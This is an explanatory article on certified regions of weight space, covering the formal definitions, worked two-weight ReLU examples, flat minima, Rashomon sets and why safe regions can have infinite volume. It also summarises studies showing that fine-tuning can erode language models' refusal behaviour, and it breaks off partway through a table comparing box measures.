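# Certified regions of weight space: guaranteeing that every neural network in a region meets a specification

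## Weights, specifications and the problem of updating a model

A certified region of weight space is a set of settings for a neural network's adjustable numbers, together with a proof that every network in the set meets a stated requirement. People often change models after training them. For example, a hospital may adapt a diagnostic model to a new scanner, or a company may adapt a language model to its own support desk. Ordinary training does not guarantee that the changed model still does what the old one did. If the change stays inside a certified region, the proof already covers the new model, so nobody needs to test it again for that requirement. Research on certified regions draws on continual learning, which studies networks that learn one task after another, and on formal verification, which proves properties of programs and other mathematical objects. *Provably Safe Model Updates*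 (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) stated the problem in its general form.

### A network as a point in a space

A feed-forward network turns an input into an output through a fixed sequence of layers. The input is a list of numbers, for instance the brightness of each pixel in an image. Each layer multiplies the incoming list by a table of weights, adds a list of biases and applies a simple non-linear function to every entry. Writing z₀ for the input x, layer k computes

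ẑₖ = Wₖ zₖ₋₁ + bₖ, then zₖ = σ(ẑₖ)

where Wₖ holds the layer's weights, bₖ its biases, and σ is the non-linear function. The last layer leaves out σ, and its result is the network's output. In a network of rectified linear units, or ReLUs, σ(t) = max(0, t), so positive numbers pass through unchanged and negative ones become zero. A classifier has one output per class, and the class with the highest output is its answer.

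The smallest interesting network has one input, one hidden unit and one output, and computes f(x) = w₂ · max(0, w₁x + b₁) + b₂. The four numbers (w₁, b₁, w₂, b₂) determine this function. For example, setting them to (2, −1, 3, 0) gives f(1) = 3. Each such setting is a point in a four-dimensional space. This space, with one axis for each weight and bias, is the network's weight space, and a point in it is usually written θ. Different points can give the same function. For example, (4, −2, 1.5, 0) gives the same output as (2, −1, 3, 0) on every input. A network that works well therefore has neighbours in weight space that work just as well.

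Real weight spaces are large. A network that takes 28-by-28-pixel images of digits through two hidden layers of 400 units to ten outputs has 478,410 weights and biases, and even a small language model has billions. During training, a loss function L(θ) measures how badly the network with weights θ does on the training data. Each step shifts the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, replacing θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where ∇L is the gradient, or slope, of the loss and η sets the length of the step. Whatever the algorithm, the total effect of training is to add a vector u to the weights, moving them from θ to θ + u.

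### Specifications

To decide whether an update has broken something in a model, one needs a numerical requirement, called a specification. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues build a specification from a score φ(θ, x, y) and a threshold δ. The score depends on the weights θ, an input x and the correct answer y, and lower scores are better. A model meets the specification if its average score over the data does not exceed δ.

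The standard example is one minus accuracy. Let φ be 0 when the network's answer is right and 1 when it is wrong. The average is then the fraction of mistakes, and δ = 0.05 means an error rate of at most 5%. A network that misclassifies 300 of 10,000 images scores 0.03 and passes. An update may add up to 200 mistakes, net, before the network fails, and it does not matter on which images they fall, since a gain on some can pay for a loss on others. (An appendix to the same paper uses minus the accuracy as the score. The threshold becomes −0.95 and the requirement stays the same.)

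"The data" here can mean either the distribution from which future inputs will come or a finite sample. The average over the distribution is the one that matters in use, but nobody can compute it. We can only compute the average over the sample, and we need a further statistical argument to draw conclusions about the distribution.

Specifications can also cover properties other than accuracy. For a language model, φ could be 1 when the model gives real help with a harmful request and 0 when it does not. The average of φ is then the rate of harmful compliance. A person or a program has to judge each answer, and this judging is a weak point.

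### How an update for one purpose damages another

Gradient steps on a new task lower the loss on that task's data. If the old data are absent, the gradient doesn't reflect harm to the old task, so training can move the weights to any values that suit the new one. This can cause catastrophic forgetting, an abrupt loss of performance on an earlier task after training on a later one. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this in weight space, where the region of networks with low error on task A overlaps the region with low error on task B. Training on B alone starts in the A region and moves towards low loss on B, but nothing makes it stop in the overlap. In one of the paper's experiments, an agent trained on ten Atari games in turn. A total score of 10 represented human-level play on all ten, but with plain gradient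 descent the total stayed below 1 because the agent never managed to play more than one game at a time.

Something similar happens to the safety training of language models. Developers first train a model to refuse harmful requests, and a later user then fine-tunes it, which means training it further on a smaller, more specialized set of examples. Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026), in *Lost in Refusal*, fine-tuned a model of 3.35 billion parameters on 1,800 harmless instructions in English, Korean and Chinese. They then gave it 291 harmful requests in each language and had an automatic classifier flag unsafe answers. The flagged share rose from 5.2% to 17.9% in Korean, but they detected no change in English. Leaving the Korean examples out of the training data made no detectable difference to the Korean rise. The classifier overstated the rise. Three native Korean readers from outside the team,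 who did not know which model had written which answer, each confirmed a rise, but only about 40% to 75% as large. One of the authors, also reading blind, did not detect a rise.

Their most useful result for the geometry of the problem came from a control. The team built two random updates of the same size as the real one in every part of the model, and neither produced a detectable rise. Distance from the starting point is therefore a poor guide to danger. Some directions in weight space are far more harmful than others, and ordinary, well-meant training can find them. (Two random updates prove nothing about the rest, of course.)

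### Test again, discourage change, or prove in advance

Re-testing after every update is enough for many purposes, but it takes computing time, causes delay and requires continued access to the old test data, which may no longer be available. It also certifies only the network tested, and a pass is weak evidence that another run of the same fine-tuning recipe would pass. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) repeated each fine-tuning run five times, changing only the random seed. In the most extreme case, the model fulfilled 73% of unsafe requests with one seed and 82% with another.

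Tests can also mislead about the very network being tested. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) found that a fine-tuned model's safety rating changed with the choice of benchmark and judge. Models fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions sometimes answered harmful requests with a single meaningless letter, and the automatic judge marked many of these answers unsafe. Fine-tuning did not always do harm in these experiments, as the two larger models ended about as safe as they began and one smaller model improved. Proofs have the same measurement problem because they rely on the score φ. If φ misjudges answers, even a correct proof will not guarantee the intended behavior.

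A different response is to change how the update happens, by charging a price for moving weights that the old task depends on. Elastic weight consolidation, or EWC, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced, is the best-known example. Training on the new task minimises

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

where L_new is the loss on the new task, θᵢ* is the value of weight i after the old task, and λ sets how much the old task counts overall. Fᵢ estimates how much performance on the old task depends on weight i; it is a diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix, which near a minimum matches the curvature of the loss. The effect resembles a spring on each weight, stiffer where the weight matters more. With λ = 1, moving a weight by 0.1 costs 0.5 if Fᵢ is 100 and only 0.005 if Fᵢ is 1. The unequal stiffness is essential. When the team gave every spring the same stiffness, the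 network kept much of the old task but could not properly learn the new one.

Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) confirmed on image classification that EWC reduces forgetting, though it makes learning new tasks slightly less efficient. Their replication, *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, has the same title as the original paper. But the penalty is finite at every point in weight space, so a large enough gain on the new task will outweigh it. The importance estimates can also be wrong. Kirkpatrick and colleagues perturbed the weights of a trained game-playing agent only in directions that, by the Fisher estimate, should have had no effect, but its score still fell. They concluded that the method was overconfident about which weights were unimportant.

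The gap can be wide in practice. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) treated safety training as the old task and fine-tuned a language model of 7 billion parameters on school mathematics. Afterwards the model complied with 66.0% of harmful prompts under plain training and 44.8% under EWC. When the new task was writing code, EWC cut harmful compliance from 46.4% to 8.7%, but the model's coding score fell from 20.7 to 8.5. Other methods in the comparison did far better. One that replays stored safety examples during fine-tuning, along with the original model's outputs on them, reduced harmful compliance after the mathematics training to 0.5%. Some of these heuristics therefore work very well, but one learns how well only by testing the updated model, which is the work the method was supposed to save.

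The remaining option is to complete the proof before the update. One computes a certified region around the current weights once, while the old data are still available, then accepts any update that stays inside and moves any that falls outside back into the region (projection). The guarantee then holds whatever data or algorithm produced the update. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues point to a regulatory use. Guidelines from the US Food and Drug Administration allow pre-planned updates to medical devices that rely on machine learning, but only where the safety of those updates can be shown in advance. Staying within the region limits what the model can learn. In the extreme case, a region containing only the current network satisfies every requirement the network already meets but permits no learning. The approach's usefulness depends on how large a region one can prove safe and whether that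 region contains good solutions to the new task.

### Verification over inputs and over weights

Formal verification of neural networks usually holds the weights fixed and lets the input vary. As Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025) describe in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation*, a precondition defines a set of inputs, a postcondition defines the acceptable outputs, and a verifier tries to prove that every input in the set leads to an acceptable output. The precondition might cover every rotation of a photograph of a car by up to a few degrees, and the postcondition might be that the answer remains "car". Such a set is infinite, so no finite number of tests can prove the claim, though a single counterexample can disprove it. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives a small example in which f(x) = x, x lies within 0.1 of 1, and the output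 must be at least 1. The input 0.99 is a counterexample.

Certified regions exchange the roles of inputs and weights, so the specification is measured on fixed data points while the weights range over a set. In the tiny example f(x) = wx, this means fixing x = 1 and checking whether the output is at least 1 for every w between 0.9 and 1.1. The claim is false because w = 0.99 gives an output of 0.99. For a whole network, the question is whether the average of φ over the data is at most δ for every θ in the region. Because the specification limits an average, a network in the region may get some images wrong, and different networks may get different images wrong, provided that none exceeds the permitted rate, whereas in the example of the car photograph a single wrong answer anywhere in the set is a violation.

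A verifier may report that a property holds, that it fails, or that the answer is unknown. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) defines a verifier as sound if the property holds whenever the verifier reports that it does, and as complete if it never returns "unknown" and is right whenever it reports a violation. Singh and colleagues note that the leading verifiers are in general incomplete, so they can fail to prove a property that holds, but any property they do prove holds.

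Overestimating the worst error rate in a region is much less harmful than underestimating it. Suppose the threshold is 5% and the worst network in the region has an error rate of 4%, but a sound, pessimistic method can show only that the rate is below 7%. The method does not certify the region, so the user has to settle for a smaller one and loses only some flexibility. If the true worst case were 7% and an unsound method gave 4%, the user could deploy networks that break the specification even though they were certified to meet it.

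A verifier that is sound in theory can also be unsound in practice. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) warns that some verifiers rely on solvers whose internal shortcuts can break soundness, and that the network that runs may differ from the one in the proof. It describes one hostile deployment in which the predicted classes flip.

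## What a certified region of weight space is

### Three definitions

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues begin with the procedure that changes the model, which they call an update mechanism and write M. Like any training method, it takes the current weights θ and a new dataset D′ and returns the vector u to add to the weights. A mechanism is δ-safe if

E[φ(θ + M(θ, D′), x, y)] ≤ δ for every dataset D′

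where E is the average over the old task's distribution of inputs x and correct answers y. The new data enter only through M, and the old task alone decides whether the result passes. "Every dataset" includes mislabelled data, data from an unrelated task, and data that an attacker picked to do as much damage as possible.

The definition doesn't require good performance on the new task, because no one could guarantee that for every dataset D′. For example, D′ might consist of photographs with random labels, from which no network could learn anything useful. Even a mechanism that always returns u = 0 is therefore δ-safe if the current network meets the specification.

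The same paper concludes that the starting network must itself qualify, because D′ may be empty. This step assumes that training on no data leaves the weights where they are. Without that assumption, a mechanism could ignore its inputs and always jump to some archived network known to be safe, which would satisfy the inequality even from an unsafe start. The next definition closes this gap by including the starting point. A locally invariant domain, or LID, is a connected set T in weight space that contains θ and satisfies

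E[φ(θ′, x, y)] ≤ δ for every θ′ in T

Since θ belongs to T, the current network must meet the specification. If its error rate is 6% and the threshold is 5%, it has no LID, even if nearby networks meet the specification, and the user must first retrain the model or relax the threshold. If the current network passes, the single point {θ} is always an LID.

Any mechanism whose results always land in T is δ-safe. The second definition therefore replaces the first's condition on all datasets, which nobody could list, with a condition on the points of a geometric region. One could also compute which models training can produce. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) defines a valid parameter space domain as a set that contains every model training could produce if up to k of the training examples were replaced. Such a domain may also include models that training could not produce,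 whereas an LID may leave out part of the safe set but never extends beyond it. If a domain covering every possible dataset lay inside the safe set, ordinary training would already be δ-safe without any restriction.

The third definition is of a maximal LID, which is one with the greatest size under a measure the user chooses, such as volume. A larger region is desirable because if T lies inside a larger region T*, the best network for the new task in T* is at least as good as the best one in T. This argument applies only when one region contains the other. If two regions merely overlap, the larger may well be less useful, since it may be wide only in directions that don't help with the new task, as Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues acknowledge.

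### The safe set, its component and the certified part

The formal definition of an LID includes the word "provably", but the inequality in it concerns only what is true. A region can satisfy the inequality without anyone being able to show it. A tiny network makes the difference visible. Take, purely as an illustration, two weights and no biases:

f(x) = w₂ · max(0, w₁x)

Suppose the only data point is x = 1 with the correct answer 1, and the output must lie between 0.5 and 1.5. In the notation above, φ is the distance |f(1) − 1| and δ is 0.5.

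If w₁ is zero or negative, the hidden unit outputs zero, so f(1) = 0 and the network fails. If w₁ is positive, f(1) = w₁w₂, and the network passes when 0.5 ≤ w₁w₂ ≤ 1.5, so w₂ must also be positive. The safe set is therefore a curved band between the hyperbolas w₂ = 0.5/w₁ and w₂ = 1.5/w₁, in the quarter of the plane where both weights are positive. The band gets thinner far from the origin but never ends. At w₁ = 1, w₂ can range from 0.5 to 1.5, but at w₁ = 10 it can range only from 0.05 to 0.15. The band is in one piece, because from any safe point one can adjust w₂ until the product is 1 and then follow the curve w₁w₂ = 1 to (1, 1), passing only through safe networks.

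Without the ReLU, the network computes f(x) = w₂w₁x. Two negative weights also have a positive product, so a second band of safe networks appears in the opposite quarter of the plane. The networks (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both compute f(x) = x, but no continuous path through safe networks joins them, because w₁ would have to pass through zero, where the output is 0 and the network is unsafe.

Let (1, 1) be the current network. The safe set consists of both bands. The connected component of the safe set around (1, 1) is the band with positive weights. It contains every network that can be reached from (1, 1) by a continuous path through safe networks. A certified region is any part of that component that someone has proved safe. One candidate is the box in which each weight lies between 0.8 and 1.2. When both weights are positive, their product increases with each, so within the box it ranges from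 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 to 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44. These two multiplications are enough to prove that all of the infinitely many networks in the box are safe. The table shows where four networks, all without the ReLU, fall relative to these sets.

| Weights (w₁, w₂) | f(1) | In the safe set | In the component around (1, 1) | In the certified box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.1, 0.9) | 0.99 | yes | yes | yes |
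| (3, 0.4) | 1.2 | yes | yes | no |
| (−1, −1) | 1 | yes | no | no |
| (1.25, 1.25) | 1.5625 | no | no | no |

The safe set and its component depend on the architecture, the data, the score and the threshold. The certified region also depends on the method of proof, so a better method can enlarge it without any change to the network. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues lose some of the component by restricting T to simple shapes such as boxes and by replacing the true worst score in the region with a sound upper bound. In the example the bound is exact, so the box misses (3, 0.4) only because of its shape. In a real network both losses occur together, and a failed certificate does not show which one caused the failure.

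Taken literally, the definition of an LID covers every connected subset of the safe set that contains θ, whether or not the subset has been proved safe. The largest LID is therefore the whole connected component containing θ, since it contains all the others. A certified region is an LID with a proof that every network in it meets the specification.

### What connectedness adds

The guarantee applies to each network separately. If every network in two boxes is safe, a rule that allows only networks from those boxes is sound, whether the boxes touch or lie far apart. In the example without the ReLU, a box around (−1, −1) would work just as well as the box around (1, 1).

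Earlier work did not require the region to be connected. In *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020), Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues studied networks whose weights follow a probability distribution, so that each draw gives a different network. They wanted the probability that a drawn network sends every input in a given set to an acceptable output. They call the set of all weights that meet this requirement the maximal safe set of weights, and any part of it a safe set of weights. The probability they wanted is the one that the distribution assigns to the maximal safe set. Because that set is in general not connected, they covered parts of it with separate boxes and added up the boxes' probabilities, which gives a sound lower bound. Restricting the boxes to a single connected component would have lowered the bound with no benefit, because a distribution over networks has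 no current network to start from.

It is less clear how often the safe set of an ordinary network is disconnected. *A Note on Connectivity of Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* (Nguyen, 2021) examines a very similar kind of set, all weights whose training loss is at most a given value. Such a set is always connected if the first hidden layer has at least N + 1 units, where N is the number of training examples, and the layers after it shrink towards the output. For 60,000 training images, that layer would need at least 60,001 units, compared with 400 in the digit classifier described earlier. The theorem also requires a loss that is a convex function of the outputs, which an error rate is not, and an activation that is strictly increasing and takes every real value. The standard ReLU does not qualify because it is flat below zero, but the leaky ReLU, which has a small slope there, does.

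Nguyen also proved that the set of perfect fits is disconnected for some networks with one hidden layer, using an obstacle similar to the one at w₁ = 0. For any choice of as many training examples as hidden units, the activations of the hidden units on those examples form a square matrix. If the target outputs of the chosen examples are linearly independent, the network can fit the data perfectly only if the determinant of this matrix is not zero. Swapping two hidden units in a network that fits perfectly, together with all their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's function unchanged but swaps two columns of the matrix, which changes the sign of the determinant. Any continuous path between the two networks must therefore cross a point where the determinant is zero and the fit fails, so the set of perfect fits has at least two separate pieces. The linear independence condition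 requires at least as many outputs as hidden units, so for a ten-class problem the proof covers at most ten hidden units. Most practical classifiers meet the conditions of neither theorem, so the theorems don't determine whether these classifiers' safe sets are connected.

Connectedness is useful mainly for computation. A search can start with the trivial region {θ} and expand it, testing as it goes, so the result is connected and contains θ. Finding a distant piece would require another starting point. A connected region also suits training, which changes the weights in small steps and would have to leave the certified region to reach a separate piece. Connectedness is unnecessary if the weights are allowed to jump, provided that every deployed network lies in one of the pieces.

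Connectedness is too weak for some uses, such as averaging the weights of two certified networks. The networks (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both give an output of 1 and lie in the same connected band, but their average, (5.5, 0.55), gives 3.025. Safe averaging requires a convex region, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. Every box is convex, so averaging is safe within a certified box, but the definition of an LID alone does not guarantee this.

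### Flat minima

In *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima* (1994), Hochreiter and Schmidhuber searched for networks that do well on unseen data by looking for flat minima, which are large connected regions of weight space where the error stays low. The weights of a network in such a region can be written down to only a few decimal places, because small changes to them don't ruin the network. By the principle of minimum description length, which favours models that take fewer bits to record, networks in flat minima are simpler and should overfit less.

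Their starting definitions are close to that of an LID. They set a tolerable error, which corresponds to δ, and look for a large connected region in which no network exceeds it. Because general regions are hard to handle, they use a box centred on the current weights instead. Its half-widths are the largest that let all the weights move at once without the error exceeding the limit. If this box could be computed exactly, it would be an LID for the training data.

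Their algorithm, flat minimum search, does not compute it exactly. *Flat Minima* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997), the fuller account, limits the change in the network's outputs and estimates that change from first derivatives, as if each output were a linear function of the weights. It also requires that moving any single weight to the edge of the box change the outputs by the same amount. In the two-weight example at (1, 1), with the output allowed to change by 0.5, both derivatives are 1, so each weight gets half of the allowance and the box runs from 0.75 to 1.25 in each direction. At the corner (1.25, 1.25) the output is 1.5625, which exceeds the limit of 1.5 by 0.0625 because the linear estimate counts the two separate changes of 0.25 but leaves out their product.

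An error of this size does little harm in flat minimum search, which uses the estimated box only as an incentive during training. The method adds to the training error a penalty that falls as the box grows, so the network drifts towards weights with wide boxes. It worked well in small tests. On a noisy two-class problem where no classifier can get below 9.27% error, ten conventionally trained networks ended 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points above that floor, and ten trained by flat minimum search ended at most 0.25 above it. But the method does not check the networks inside the final box, so the box is not certified. It also changes the network to obtain a large box, whereas certification measures the region around a network that is already fixed.

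*Flat oceans* (Lanzillotta and Hofmann, 2026), a recent successor, looks for large convex regions in which a network's outputs on a given dataset stay constant or nearly so. This is stricter than a specification, which limits only the average score. A theorem guarantees that the outputs are exactly constant in one family of these regions. If a change to a layer's weights makes no difference for any input that the layer receives from the dataset, the network's outputs on the dataset stay the same, however large the change is. For example, if a pixel is zero in every image, the weights leading from it can take any value. The theorem covers only the dataset, so a new image where that pixel is not zero could produce a very different output.

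Such changes accounted for few of the harmless directions that Lanzillotta and Hofmann found in a digit classifier with three hidden layers of 128 units, with none in the second layer and at most 15% in the third. The remaining directions are harmless as long as no unit's activation function changes slope, so it also matters how far the weights can move before a change of slope has an effect. In a smaller network, the median distance was about 300 times as great in the harmless directions as in arbitrary ones. That figure comes from randomly sampled directions, and a sample can miss a bad direction that lies between good ones.

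### Rashomon sets

Another neighbouring idea has lent its name to certified regions, which invites confusion. Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon* (1950) shows four characters giving different accounts of the same crimes. The statistician Leo Breiman borrowed the title for a common situation in data analysis, in which many different models describe the same data about equally well. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as all models f in a chosen class that satisfy

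L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε

where L is the average loss on the training data, f* is the best model in the class and ε is a small tolerance. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) uses the same definition and gives a drop in accuracy of 1–3% as a typical tolerance.

The Rashomon set's threshold is relative to the best model. If the best model makes 2% errors and the tolerance is one percentage point, the set contains the models with at most 3% errors. A safe set with δ = 5% stays the same even if someone finds a better model. An appendix to *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) describes a variant of the Rashomon set that contains every model whose loss is within an absolute limit, plus a fixed reference model. If the reference model meets the limit and the model class consists of networks of one architecture, this variant has the same form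 as the safe set.

A Rashomon set also normally contains functions rather than weight vectors, so the networks (1, 1) and (2, 0.5) from the example count as a single member, and the class may consist of decision trees, which have no weight space. The set doesn't have to be connected either. Semenova and colleagues, comparing it with flat minima, note that it can include good models from several separate valleys of the loss. They study the size of the set because a large set makes it more likely that some accurate model is also simple, fair or easy to interpret. Outside special cases such as linear regression, they estimate the size by sampling. A model belongs to the set if its loss is low, and nothing has to be proved about neighbouring models.

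*SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) uses "Rashomon set" in another sense, to mean a region of weight space in which every policy (a network that chooses actions) is certified to be safe on the original task. In practice, Anisimov and colleagues follow the LID framework and compute a box around the starting policy, so their Rashomon set is a certified region. The certificate covers only safety, so policies in the set need not perform almost as well as the best one, as they would under the older meaning. Anisimov and colleagues point out that it does not guarantee that a policy inside the region reaches the goal, on either the old task or the new one. If the starting policy fails their safety test, the set is empty and the algorithm stops.

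## When a largest region exists

### Largest by inclusion and largest by volume

"Largest" can mean that a region contains every other candidate, or that no other candidate has a greater volume. Under the first meaning, the largest LID is the connected component of the safe set that contains the current network θ. It exists whenever θ meets the specification, because the union of all connected sets of safe networks that contain θ is itself safe and connected.

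Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues instead define the maximal LID as the one with the greatest size. If size is measured by volume, the component is always a solution, because none of its subsets has a larger volume. But if the component's volume is infinite, very different regions can tie with it.

This happens in the two-weight example f(x) = w₂ · max(0, w₁x), whose safe networks form the band 0.5 ≤ w₁w₂ ≤ 1.5 with both weights positive. At a given w₁ the band has height 1.5/w₁ − 0.5/w₁ = 1/w₁, so its area between w₁ = a and w₁ = b is ln(b/a). This grows without limit as b increases, so the band's total area is infinite. A region that follows the curve w₁w₂ = 1 from (1, 1) with no thickness, and fills the band only beyond w₁ = 1,000, also has infinite area, so it counts as a maximal LID by area. But near (1, 1) it permits only movements along the curve, which don't change the network's function.

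### Why ReLU networks have safe regions of infinite volume

The infinite area found with two weights is a case of a more general result, which Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) proved in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* while examining the claim that flat minima generalise better. They interpret the 1997 definition of a flat minimum in terms of the volume of the largest connected set, by inclusion, that contains the minimum θ and in which the loss stays below L(θ) + ε. Their Theorem 2 shows that this volume is infinite for every ε > 0 in a ReLU network with one hidden layer and no biases, provided neither layer's weights are all zero at θ.

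The proof starts from a property of the ReLU. For any α > 0, max(0, αt) = α · max(0, t). Multiplying θ₁ by α therefore multiplies the output of every hidden unit by α, and dividing θ₂ by α cancels the effect. The transformation

T_α: (θ₁, θ₂) → (αθ₁, θ₂/α)

changes the weights but leaves the network's function the same on every input.

Because the loss is continuous, there is a small cube B around θ, of half-width r, in which the loss stays below the limit. If r is small enough, θ₁ is also nonzero everywhere in the cube. The cube's volume is v = (2r)^(n₁+n₂), which is positive. Every network in the transformed cube T_α(B) computes the same function as some network in B, so its loss is also below the limit. As α moves away from 1, the transformed cube moves continuously away from B, so the union of all these copies is a connected set that contains θ.

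T_α stretches n₁ directions by a factor of α and shrinks n₂ directions by the same factor, so the copy T_α(B) has volume v · α^(n₁−n₂), where v is the volume of B. If n₁ is greater than n₂, the volume grows without limit as α increases. If n₁ is smaller, it grows without limit as α approaches zero. If the two are equal, every copy has volume v, and Dinh and colleagues choose an α large enough that T_α(B) does not overlap B. Applying T_α repeatedly then gives infinitely many separate copies, whose total volume is infinite.

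The two-weight network has n₁ = n₂ = 1. Let B be the box certified earlier, in which both weights lie between 0.8 and 1.2. With α = 3, the next copy has w₁ between 2.4 and 3.6 and w₂ between about 0.267 and 0.4, and the one after that has w₁ between 7.2 and 10.8 and w₂ between about 0.089 and 0.133. Each copy has area 0.16 and is longer and thinner than the last.

The argument extends to deeper networks and to networks with biases, as long as each hidden bias is scaled along with the weights entering its unit. Each hidden unit can also be scaled separately. *Symmetries, Flat Minima, and the Conserved Quantities of Gradient Flow* (Zhao, Walters and colleagues, 2022) shows that in a network with one hidden layer, the rescaled versions of a typical network form a surface with as many dimensions as there are hidden units, provided the hidden layer is no wider than the larger of the input and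 output layers.

### From a loss to a specification

Dinh and colleagues state the theorem for a minimum of the loss, but the proof uses only the small cube and the rescaling, so it also works for a specification that the network meets with a margin. Suppose the average score is continuous in the weights and the current network scores 0.03 against a threshold of 0.05. The margin of 0.02 serves as ε. All networks in some small cube around the current one score below 0.05, the cube's rescaled copies have the same scores, and together they form a connected safe region of infinite volume. Without a margin, the conclusion can fail. If the two-weight network had to output exactly 1, the safe set would be the curve w₁w₂ = 1, which has infinite length but no area.

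An error rate needs separate treatment because the score jumps from 0 to 1 when an answer changes. If the dataset is finite and no two classes tie exactly for first place on any example, a small enough change to the weights leaves every answer the same. The error rate is then constant in a small cube, and the rest of the proof holds.

Replacing the ReLU does not necessarily avoid the problem. For networks with the S-shaped activation tanh, *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) lists sign flips instead of continuous rescaling, so a cube cannot be moved away in the same manner. But an error rate depends only on which output is highest, and *Deep Networks on Toroids* (Pittorino, Ferraro and colleagues, 2022) points out that multiplying the whole last layer by any positive number does not change any answer. Scaling up the last layer therefore turns a small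 safe cube into safe regions of unlimited volume, whatever activation function the earlier layers use.

Dinh and colleagues concluded that volume cannot explain why some minima generalise better, since by this measure all minima are equally flat. Similarly, comparing volumes does not show which of two specifications leaves more freedom. If a network meets both a 1% and a 5% threshold with some margin, each threshold gives a component of infinite volume.

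### Restrictions that make volume useful

One fix is to limit the size of the weights. In the two-weight example, the band's area falls to about 4.65 if no weight may exceed 10, and to about 9.26 if the limit is 100. Both areas are finite, but they depend on the limit as much as on the network. An ordinary penalty on squared weights does not have the same effect, because it excludes nothing from the safe set. It does favour the smaller weights among rescaled versions of a network, as Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026) note in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*.

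Another repair is to count all rescaled versions of a network as one. Pittorino and colleagues scale the weights entering each hidden unit to length 1, adjust the outgoing weights to compensate, and fix the length of the last layer. The normalised networks, described without their biases, then lie on a product of spheres, whose total volume is finite. In the two-weight example, setting w₁ to 1 reduces the whole band to the interval from 0.5 to 1.5 for w₂, which has length 1. *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (2024) applies the same principle to distances, using a metric that rescaling doesn't change. Normalising has a drawback for certification, because a simple region in normalised coordinates, such as the interval above, becomes curved in the original weights, where projecting an update onto it is harder.

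Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues restrict the search to boxes to make the computation tractable, which also excludes the long curved regions in Dinh's proof. A box containing both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) also contains (10, 1), where the output is 10. A safe box can still have infinite volume, because it can be infinitely wide in the directions that Lanzillotta and Hofmann proved harmless at any distance, such as the weights leading from an always-zero pixel. One must then limit these weights too, or leave them out of the measure.

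### The largest box in the two-weight example

Let a box allow w₁ to range from l₁ to u₁ and w₂ from l₂ to u₂, all positive. The lowest output in the box is l₁l₂ and the highest is u₁u₂, so the box is safe exactly when l₁l₂ ≥ 0.5 and u₁u₂ ≤ 1.5. Its area is

(u₁ − l₁)(u₂ − l₂) = u₁u₂ + l₁l₂ − (u₁l₂ + l₁u₂)

The sum of two positive numbers is at least twice the square root of their product, so the last bracket is at least 2√(u₁u₂ · l₁l₂). The area is therefore at most (√(u₁u₂) − √(l₁l₂))², which is at most (√1.5 − √0.5)² = 2 − √3, or about 0.268. A box reaches this bound when l₁l₂ = 0.5 and u₁/l₁ = u₂/l₂ = √3.

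These conditions leave l₁ free, so there are infinitely many largest boxes, which are rescaled copies of one another. Those with l₁ between about 0.577 and 0.866 contain the current network (1, 1). At the lower end of this range, w₁ runs from 0.577 to 1 and w₂ from 0.866 to 1.5, so w₁ cannot increase. At the upper end, the two intervals are swapped, so w₂ cannot increase. In the symmetric case, both weights run from about 0.707 to 1.225. Area cannot be used to choose among these boxes, although they allow quite different updates.

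If outputs of exactly 0.5 and 1.5 were unsafe, there would be no largest box. A box that included its own edges could have an area arbitrarily close to 2 − √3 but never equal to it, though this makes no practical difference.

Anisimov and colleagues require the box to be centred on the current weights, whereas Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues let the two ends of each interval move separately as long as the current weights stay inside. Centring can make the largest possible box smaller. For a square centred on (1, 1), the upper corner (1 + a, 1 + a) reaches the limit when a = √1.5 − 1, or about 0.225. The area is then about 0.202, a quarter less than that of the best uncentred box, and no other centred box has a larger area. The output at the lower corner is still 0.601, so the square leaves some of the permitted range unused.

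No single safe box contains all the others. Many safe boxes, of different sizes, cannot be extended in any direction without admitting an unsafe network. In an extreme case, w₂ is fixed at 1 and w₁ runs from 0.5 to 1.5. This box is a line segment with zero area, yet widening the range of either weight, however slightly, admits an unsafe network. Lanzillotta and Hofmann had the same problem with their linear spaces of harmless weight changes, which they built layer by layer until they could add nothing more. For networks trained on only 1,000 images, starting from the input gave a space of 6,719 dimensions, while starting from the output gave 7,999.

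### How to measure a box

The volume of a box is the product of its widths. In a large network this product is too large or too small for a computer to store. If each of the digit classifier's 478,410 intervals had width 0.01, the volume would be 10 to the power −956,820. Anisimov and colleagues therefore maximise the sum of the logarithms of the half-widths, which ranks centred boxes in the same order as volume does. Adding up the widths is simpler but can rank the boxes differently. The table compares four safe boxes in the two-weight example.

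| Range of w₁ | Range of w₂ | Product of widths | Sum of log-widths | Sum of widths | Range of f(1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.707 to 1.225 | 0.707 to 1.225 | 0.268 | −1.32 | 1.04 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
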